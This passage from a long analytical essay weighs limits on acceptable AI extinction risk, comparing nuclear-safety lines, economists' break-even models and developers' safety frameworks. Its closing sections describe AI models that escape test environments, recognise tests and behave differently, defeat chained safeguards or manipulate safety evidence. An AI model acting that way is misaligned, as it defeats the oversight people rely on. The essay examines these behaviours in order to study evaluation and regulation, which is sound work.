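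The gap is smaller if the meltdown figure applies to each reactor and the extinction figure to all AI systems together. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, each at one in 10 million a year, the combined risk of a meltdown would be about one in 25,000 a year. Russell's range is 4,000 to 40,000 times stricter than that. For a meltdown with 1,000 deaths, his range is still 200 to 2,000 times more lenient than slope 1.

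The starting figure also varies. In Munich, by Koch's account, Russell put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year and still arrived at one in 100 million for extinction. HSE's 1988 figure for a whole reactor programme was one considerable accident in 10,000 years. Dividing that by Russell's factor of 10 to 100 would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. The comparison with reactors is better taken as showing only that people should accept a much lower risk of extinction than of a meltdown. That is hard to dispute, but it does not set a specific limit.

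A regulator also cannot work backwards from Russell's figure to limits for smaller accidents. A line of slope 1 through one in 100 million a year at 8.3 billion deaths has a C of 83, so it would allow one AI accident that killed 1,000 people every 12 years. Russell has described possible AI disasters, such as a small engineered pandemic or an attack on communications, that could kill thousands or millions, and would not want a rule that tolerated them so often. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asks governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, and the asteroid benchmark could supply only the level for extinction.

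### How far above the limit are the estimates?

People who run AI companies have put the danger at many times Russell's limit. Whitworth lists three company heads' estimates of the chance that AI does catastrophic harm to humanity, which people might survive. Russell told Handelsblatt that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, had given a range for the chance of extinction itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-10 risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

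These reports give no time period for any of the four estimates, so converting them into yearly risks requires an assumption. The table spreads each estimate evenly over a century.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Yearly risk over a century | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 10% | Catastrophic harm | 0.11% | 105,000 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% | Catastrophic harm | 0.22% | 223,000 |
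| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Catastrophic harm | 0.29% | 287,000 |
| Emmett Shear, formerly OpenAI | 5% to 50% | Extinction | 0.05% to 0.69% | 51,000 to 690,000 |

Toby Ord's estimate of one in six is for the next century and works out at about 180,000 times the limit. However, it covers existential catastrophes from every cause, not only AI.

The assumed period explains why Russell's multiples differ. In Munich, Russell said that companies were off by a factor of 10 million, which is one in 10 divided by one in 100 million. That is correct only if the whole 10 per cent risk falls within a single year. Whitworth quotes Russell as calling AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which is the more defensible claim. Against a limit of one in 100 million a year, a 10 per cent risk is about 100,000 times too high if spread over a century and about a million times too high if spread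 over a decade. A total risk of 10 per cent would meet the limit only if it were spread over about 10.5 million years.

These estimates are personal guesses, and the court in Musk's case would not let Russell rely on them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed him to testify that AI poses substantial risks, but excluded his opinion that they could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's extinction probabilities without adopting them, and the judge ruled that an expert may not merely pass on hearsay. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that in April the judge also barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe scenarios before the jury. The pretrial order concerned the evidence for the size of the risk, so it does not affect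 whether one in 100 million is the right limit.

The guesses would have to be far too high for AI to meet the benchmark. Even if Pichai's 10 per cent were spread over a century and only one in 1,000 of the catastrophes killed everyone, the yearly extinction risk would be about one in a million, which is 100 times Russell's limit.

A developer might argue that AI deserves a higher limit because it brings benefits and asteroids do not. Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI at all, citing the specialised protein-folding models whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. If so, only benefits that narrower systems could not provide could justify a higher limit.

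## Economic models that trade extinction risk for benefits

Russell's benchmark does not include the benefits of AI, which have to be argued separately. Limit lines also exclude them, and ALARP usually weighs only the cost of safety measures against the risk they remove. Several economists have instead set the limit at the chance of extinction that would exactly cancel AI's expected gains, so any smaller chance would be worth taking. Their limits are mostly above one in 1,000, and one calculation gives 97 per cent.

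### The break-even formula

Let W₀ be the total well-being that people can expect without an AI system, and W₁ the total with it if nothing goes wrong. Extinction counts as zero. If p is the one-off probability that the system kills everyone, releasing it raises expected well-being when

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁

If AI would double the value of the future, maximising expected value justifies an extinction risk of up to one half, because an even chance of extinction or a future twice as good has the same expected value as carrying on without AI. If AI would improve the future by 1 per cent, the limit is just under 1 per cent. The number of people doesn't affect these limits, because it multiplies the value of both options. On an F-N graph, by contrast, the limit for extinction is so low because the number of deaths is so large.

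Doubling people's incomes would not double the value of their lives, since extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists describe this with a curvature parameter, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being never passes a fixed ceiling:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption compared with today's, and ū is the ceiling. (At γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no ceiling.)

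The value of ū depends on how much people value being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), starts from the value of about $10 million that US policy puts on a life. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. With γ at 2, ū is then 7. Well-being is 6 today, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles and can never exceed 7, so a permanent doubling justifies a risk of up to 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

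| Curvature (γ) | Cut-off if consumption doubles | If it rises tenfold | If it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

### Growth and longer lives

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, each year of using it carries some risk of extinction, and society chooses when to stop. Another year of use adds 10 per cent to consumption, while the expected loss is the yearly risk multiplied by the value of life, which is set at six years' consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, so society should stop at once. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely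 made up".

In the 1 per cent case, people value their lives more as they become richer, until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption and the gamble is no longer worthwhile. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years. People who survive are then 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. With γ at 2, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

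The other model has a single gamble, whose outcome is decided on the day AI is released. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births.

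| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. Longer lives raise it far more, because the limit on how much consumption can add does not apply to extra years of life. In Jones's simple example, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the years of life, which justifies a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

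Giving more weight to the future normally lowers the cut-off, which falls to zero when an endless, undiscounted future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that a lower discount rate can push the cut-off above 90 per cent, even with γ at 3. This happens because the birth rate stays fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts the extra people as a gain. The result is hard to accept because it means that a planner who cares more about the distant future would tolerate a 90 per cent risk of extinction.

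A blog reply, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, shows how much the acceptable extinction risk depends on the value placed on a larger population. In its example, AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 per cent if a population twice as large counts as twice as good, and 8 per cent if the value of each extra person falls steeply as the population grows.

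Jones also points out that the models treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one in 10 chance of extinction, since each person's own risk is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and models that reflected this would have lower cut-offs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers one reason, which is that people who are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, and extinction removes that hedge.

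### A limit of 0.28 per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop an AI system that will take over running the economy. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent. The planner then accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 per cent. The limit is about 0.001 per cent when γ is 2 and 45 per cent when γ is 1.

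The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss 196 years away counts for 0.28 per cent of the same loss today, so the two results are equivalent.

In the baseline case, the planner never accepts AI if the yearly extinction risk keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, without an upper bound. When Growiec and Prettner let the risk level off instead, the planner accepts a long-run risk of up to about one in 11,000 a year, which happens to be just under HSE's ceiling for individual risk to the public.

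Growiec and Prettner say they differ from Jones in allowing for AI that is safe at first and becomes dangerous later. They also leave out medical benefits. Neither difference explains why the results differ for an immediate, one-off risk when AI does not lengthen lives. In that case, with a γ of 2, the acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent in Jones's model and about 0.001 per cent in theirs, even though they assume much faster growth.

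Most of that gap comes from the value assigned to being alive. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, well-being is zero at subsistence income and depends on how far above it people are. Their cut-offs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, a figure that may simply be annual consumption in dollars. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six for Jones. Well-being is already so close to its ceiling that AI can add almost nothing to it. Replacing 430 with six, while keeping the other assumptions the same, raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

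Jones's figure has better support because it comes from values that governments use for safety decisions. But like HSE's value per death, it leaves out what people would pay for humanity to continue.

### A cut-off is not a target

A risk below the cut-off may still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In the baseline case, extinction has a 1 per cent chance of happening after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The optimal level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Across a wide range of assumptions, optimal spending averages above 8 per cent of GDP, with no weight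 on future generations.

Jones's two papers together imply that a society with γ = 2 could accept a 1 per cent risk in return for 10 per cent growth and should still spend enormous sums on safety. This resembles HSE's tolerable band, except that Jones derives the upper limit from the benefits.

The acceptable risk also depends on when the benefits arrive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth until most of them are automated, whereas damage to a single weak point, such as the financial system, could be very costly. If the gains come later than the dangers, discounting reduces W₁ and the acceptable risk falls.

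### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person's remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching the system therefore increases life expectancy if

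(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be one in three.

Few people would take a 96 per cent chance of dying today for a 4 per cent chance of living to 1,400. Bostrom accepts that most would refuse even a coin flip between death and twice their remaining lifespan, and in later versions of the model each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which lowers the cut-off in the simple comparison only to 93 per cent.

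Discounting has a larger effect. If someone has a constant yearly chance m of dying and discounts the future at 3 per cent, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.03 + m) years. That is about 18 years now and 33 years after a successful launch, so the cut-off falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

All these cut-offs compare launching now with never launching, but waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and would be 10 per cent after a year of testing. Both figures may be below the cut-off, yet releasing the system today would probably be a bad choice. When Bostrom adds safety research to the model, the best delay is often a few months or years, preferably after the system exists and researchers can test it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is also the better choice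 in some cases.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* drew strong criticism in its forum discussion. One reader feared that people would cite the calculation to support faster AI development, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Existing people also care about more than their own lifespans, and many want their children to live and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people alone was not an all-things-considered view but could be part of a more plausible one.

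### Why the limits are so much higher

The next table compares some of these limits. HSE's line, extended to extinction, allows 0.01 expected deaths a year.

| Model | Acceptable one-off risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | 0.28% | 23 million |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 410 million |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth, death rate halved | 29% | 2.4 billion |
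| Bostrom, simple model | 97% | 8.1 billion |

Most of the difference comes from counting benefits. If HSE's extinction limit of 1.2 × 10⁻¹² were applied to a single release, it would be the break-even risk for an AI system that improved the future by about one part in 800 billion. For a person with 40 years left to live, that improvement is like an extra 1.5 milliseconds of life. Anyone who expects AI to cure even one serious disease will calculate a far higher break-even risk.

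Discounting also keeps the limits high, because it makes the lost future finite and fairly small. The ceiling on well-being lowers them, because it caps what AI can add.

Bostrom's result depends most on leaving out future people. If one adds Kent's 10¹⁷ future people, each living for 100 years, and assumes that AI would not change their lives, extinction would eliminate 10¹⁹ years of life, while a successful launch would add only about 10¹³ years for people alive today. The acceptable risk would then fall from 97 per cent to about one in 900,000. If AI also lengthened every future life 35-fold, the acceptable risk would return to 97 per cent. But those gains count in favour of launching now only if future people could not get them from a safer system built later.

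### Consent and repeated gambles

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A patient can refuse surgery, but whoever releases a system that might kill everyone decides for 8.3 billion people. Growiec and Prettner expect that the people deciding will be a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to such risks.

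Jones's figures show how far people with different levels of consumption could disagree about accepting the risk from AI. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six years of their own consumption to the average American, 13 to someone who consumes twice as much, and two and a half to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the average person should accept but the richer one should refuse. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the average person should also refuse, while the poorer one should still accept. These conflicts are lost when only the average is used, and the winners cannot compensate the losers after an extinction.

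Bostrom expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom mentions being 58 in *Full speed ahead*, but still finds arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Applying the formula repeatedly also lets the risk of extinction accumulate. Suppose each of a series of AI systems would double the value of the future, and society accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction each time. After ten gambles, the future is worth 1,024 times as much if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is one in 1,024. The expected value is unchanged, yet humanity is almost certainly extinct. Smaller risks accumulate more slowly. At 4.9 per cent per release, the chance of survival falls below half after 14 releases, and at 0.28 per cent it does so after about 250.

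*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* makes the same objection to repeatedly applying a high cut-off, and adds that the risk must fall exponentially over time for the total risk to stay finite. Jones's simpler model partly avoids this problem because people have more to lose as they get richer, and eventually stop taking the risk. A regulator who used the one-off formula would have to recalculate the cut-off after each success or set a limit in advance for the whole series of risks.

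HSE would normally reject many of these gambles whatever their benefits, because they exceed its public ceiling of one in 10,000 a year. A 0.28 per cent risk that fell within one year would be 28 times that ceiling, and a 4.9 per cent risk would be 490 times. A regulator could require a system to pass the break-even test and also stay below a fixed ceiling.

The modellers reply that people also die if AI is refused. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that nobody has asked the seriously ill whether they consent to waiting. That is 62 million deaths a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay leads to as many expected deaths as a 0.75 per cent chance of extinction, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

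This exaggerates the harm of delay, because no AI system could stop all deaths on the day of its release. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Such treatments might also come from specialised AI or ordinary medical research. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for a safer system would harm them less than waiting ten years does at present death rates.

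## AI developers' risk thresholds and the evidence a tiny limit would need

HSE's limit line, Russell's benchmark and the economists' break-even figures are all risk thresholds, because each caps the probability of a harm. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might decide that a model able to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards, and then test whether its own model can do that. It can do so without estimating how likely an attack is. This is a serious advantage, because it is doubtful that any evidence could show that an AI system's yearly extinction risk was as low as 10⁻⁸, let alone 10⁻¹².

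### From a limit on harm to a test of abilities

Koessler and colleagues want developers to use both kinds of threshold. They present F-N diagrams and ALARP as models from other industries, and suggest that a developer first set a risk threshold and then work out which abilities would push the risk above it. This requires a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to harm.

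Suppose a regulator lets a new AI model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic. Ten groups try to start one each year, and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of success. Help with laboratory problems would raise that chance to 1 in 200,000, so a model that can give such help adds

10 × (1/200,000 − 1/2,000,000) = 0.000045 a year

which is 4.5 times the limit. The ability to solve laboratory problems therefore becomes a capability threshold. If safeguards stop nine of the ten groups from getting help, the addition falls to 0.0000045 and the developer may release the model. All these figures are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them too.

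Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Expressing different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for managers to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Engineers also remain free to find cheaper ways to meet the limit.

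Their main counterargument is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A strict limit also rewards low estimates, which are easy to produce when there is so much uncertainty. One remedy they suggest is to have each assessor judge only one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

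Someone also has to choose the limit. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that acceptable yearly frequencies for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues argue, however, that companies already set a limit implicitly whenever they release a model.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds, and an estimate above the risk threshold might oblige a company to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. If estimates became more reliable, the risk threshold would have more influence on decisions. For now, an extinction limit used in this way would resemble the Dutch orientation value, which authorities may exceed if they give their reasons.

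Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, ask for a firmer commitment, in which every developer states a level of risk that it will not exceed, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. In the short term they would accept a scenario with a numerical probability, such as a chance of at most 10 per cent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the level through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft.

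### What developers have promised

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published frameworks and puts capability thresholds first among the features they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none explained how it would choose such a level. The evaluation covered only published frameworks, so a company could be using such a level privately.

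In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised to focus on requests where mass-casualty weapons or cyberterrorism created a "non-trivial risk of more than one hundred deaths" or of damage costing more than $1 billion (xAI, 2025). On an F-N graph, this sets the number of deaths, N, but not the frequency, F. HSE's line allows accidents that kill 100 or more people once in 10,000 years, and the Dutch line allows them once in 10 million years. A reader could call either chance trivial.

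The wording also applied to each request separately and set no yearly limit. If xAI had counted a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as trivial, users could have sent 10,000 requests with that risk in a year. Together, those requests would have had about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, 100 times what HSE's line allows.

In December, xAI (2025) replaced the figure with a definition from Californian law, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) has no death figure. The company promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it publishes neither the criteria nor the margin. It also says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict.

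The December framework did set two numerical limits on test results. xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The 1-in-20 limit is laxer than it looks, because a person who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success.

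Anthropic has moved away from a fixed standard. Under the first version of its policy, it would pause if it could not apply the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It fears that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

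One of these recommendations is that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy does not specify how large an increase counts as substantial. If the catastrophe were extinction, raising its probability by one percentage point would add 83 million expected deaths, and raising it by one in a million would add 8,300. Anthropic is much more exact about AI abilities. One of its thresholds depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress in AI, and a footnote gives the arithmetic.

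The next table compares how some developers describe the harm and its likelihood. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "Non-trivial" |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
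| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | "Significantly" or "substantially" higher |

Some frameworks may not cover extinction. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) focuses on capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI as exploratory and attached no risk acceptance criteria to them.

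### Marginal risk

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues consider this sensible where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, as long as the developer states the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

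The result depends on the baseline. Developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Some of these baselines rise with every release. Suppose a rule lets each new model add one in 10 million to the yearly probability of extinction, compared with the models already available. A hundred releases could all comply and together add one in 100,000, or 83,000 expected deaths a year. *Open Problems* uses the analogy of the boiling frog to describe how such gradual increases can go unnoticed.

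Competitors' models make an especially weak baseline. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can include the other's model in its baseline and report almost no marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

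That reasoning is partly convincing for misuse. If terrorists can already get the same instructions from another company's model, refusing to provide them achieves little. The reasoning is much less convincing for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds another chance of disaster, however dangerous the first one is. Koessler and colleagues class rogue AI as a new risk, which means the baseline is zero and the developer must count all of the risk.

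A limit can be based on marginal risk if the baseline stays fixed and somebody has judged that baseline acceptable. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Railways have long accident records, so an engineer can estimate the existing level of risk. For advanced AI, the risk from existing state-of-the-art systems is itself in dispute.

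### What regulators ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, while the Californian definition gives no frequency and uses only the word "material". The definition also doesn't distinguish an incident with 51 victims from the death of everyone. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, which gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

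The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a tolerability rule. According to *Open Problems*, a developer must apply risk acceptance criteria and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and users who get around safeguards. The developer must also explain why it decided to go ahead and, under some conditions, bring in independent assessors.

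But the code sets no acceptable probability. A developer may express its risk estimate as a range of percentages or in a word such as "moderate", so it can comply without giving a number. If it chose a numerical limit, the safety margin would make the evidence harder to find. With a tenfold margin, a developer using Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would have to show that the risk was below one in a billion a year.

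Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to help developers and governments choose thresholds. They define intolerable risk broadly, to include severe harm to human rights and unwelcome changes in social values as well as mass deaths. They recommend setting likelihood against severity, much as an F-N graph does, and leaving adequate margins of safety.

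Raman and colleagues doubt that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes can produce a clear line, and expect "a very broad plausible range" instead. If the range for extinction runs from one in 1,000 to one in a billion a year, Russell's limit lies inside it, and whether a system passes depends on which end a regulator uses. Raman and colleagues advise erring on the side of safety and settling for "good, not perfect" thresholds. A regulator following that advice would use the upper end, which exceeds Russell's limit, so the system would fail.

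### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a developer does produce a careful argument that its system has a yearly extinction risk of 10⁻¹². Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They were writing about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, but the logic is general. If q is the chance that the argument is flawed, the full probability of disaster is

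P = (1 − q) × (risk if the argument is sound) + q × (risk if it is flawed)

An argument can be flawed because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about six megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take almost no part in the reaction.

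The table uses a q of 1 in 1,000, which is optimistic for a new field, and assumes that the risk is 10⁻¹² a year if the argument is sound. HSE's line, extended to extinction, allows 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year.

| Yearly risk if the argument is flawed | Total yearly risk | Against HSE's line | Against Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 83 million times too high | 10,000 times too high |
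| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 830,000 times too high | 100 times too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 8,300 times too high | About equal |
| 1 in a billion | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 times too high | Far below |

In the first three rows, the developer's own figure has almost no effect on the totals, which would be the same even if that figure were 10⁻²⁰. The totals depend almost entirely on the chance that the developer's argument is flawed and on how dangerous the system would be if so.

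A flaw does not make disaster certain, or even likely. Brookhaven's physicists could use the survival of the stars to put an upper limit on the risk if there was a flaw, but AI developers have no such natural record. They would have to guess the figure in the first column, and informed people's guesses differ enormously.

More arguments help if their flaws are independent. Two arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would both be flawed one time in a million, and four would all be flawed one time in a trillion. But if one flaw in every 100 is a mistaken assumption that all four arguments share, all four would fail about one time in 100,000, and a fifth argument relying on the same assumption would not help.

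Aircraft engineers do have evidence for very low failure rates. American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once in about 114,000 years of flying for one plane. If two systems fail independently, each once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 32,000, and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a large error in the estimate would soon show up in the accident figures. Copies of an AI model don't fail independently, because they all share any flaw acquired in training.

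### A short record and suspicious models

People have used AI chatbots on a large scale only since late 2022. Surviving four years rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant yearly extinction risk above 53 per cent. Ruling out a yearly risk above 10⁻⁸ with the same confidence would take about 300 million years of survival, and ruling out one above 10⁻¹² would take three trillion. The Bureau of Reclamation had 10,300 dam-years of data, and dams change slowly. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so even a good safety record soon applies to systems that few people use.

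An alternative is to divide the route to disaster into steps and estimate each one separately. *Open Problems* reports that researchers have used this approach for nine models of cyber risk, starting from the level of danger without AI and using test results to estimate how much AI adds. For loss of control, the relevant historical data do not exist. Multiplying the steps can also give false reassurance. If an AI system would have to defeat five safeguards and had a 1 in 100 chance against each, its chance of defeating all five would be one in 10 billion. But a system able to defeat the first might well be able to defeat the rest. If it then had an even chance against each of the others, the result would be

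0.01 × 0.5⁴ = 0.000625

or about one in 1,600, which is six million times higher.

Tests can partly make up for the missing record, since a developer can put a model through thousands of simulated situations. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure would show a rate below roughly 1 in 3,300. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million such tests, and each would have to be as demanding as a year of real use.

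Even a large improvement in test results could fall far short of the evidence a tiny limit would need. Suppose a developer deliberately weakens a test environment, and its new model breaks out in 3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 40 per cent for the previous model. Most of these breakouts would come nowhere near causing a catastrophe, so the developer might reasonably rate the risk as low. But a regulator could not tell from that rating, or from the failure rate behind it, whether the extinction risk is one in 10,000 or one in a trillion.

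A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In its December 2025 framework, xAI warned that a model might then change its behaviour, intentionally or not, and said that developers still find realistic tests hard to build.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, the tests that made it suspicious don't show how it would behave outside a test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it is unsuspecting, so the upper bound on its failure rate when unsuspecting is about 7 per cent, instead of the 0.3 per cent that all 1,000 would give. Even those 40 may mislead, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down.

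Running more tests does not solve this. If a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, even a million clean results would not show how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot guarantee it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned AI, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and wants assessors to consider the possibility that these systems have manipulated key evidence. Such manipulation could undermine several safety arguments at once.

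### A ban or a useless number

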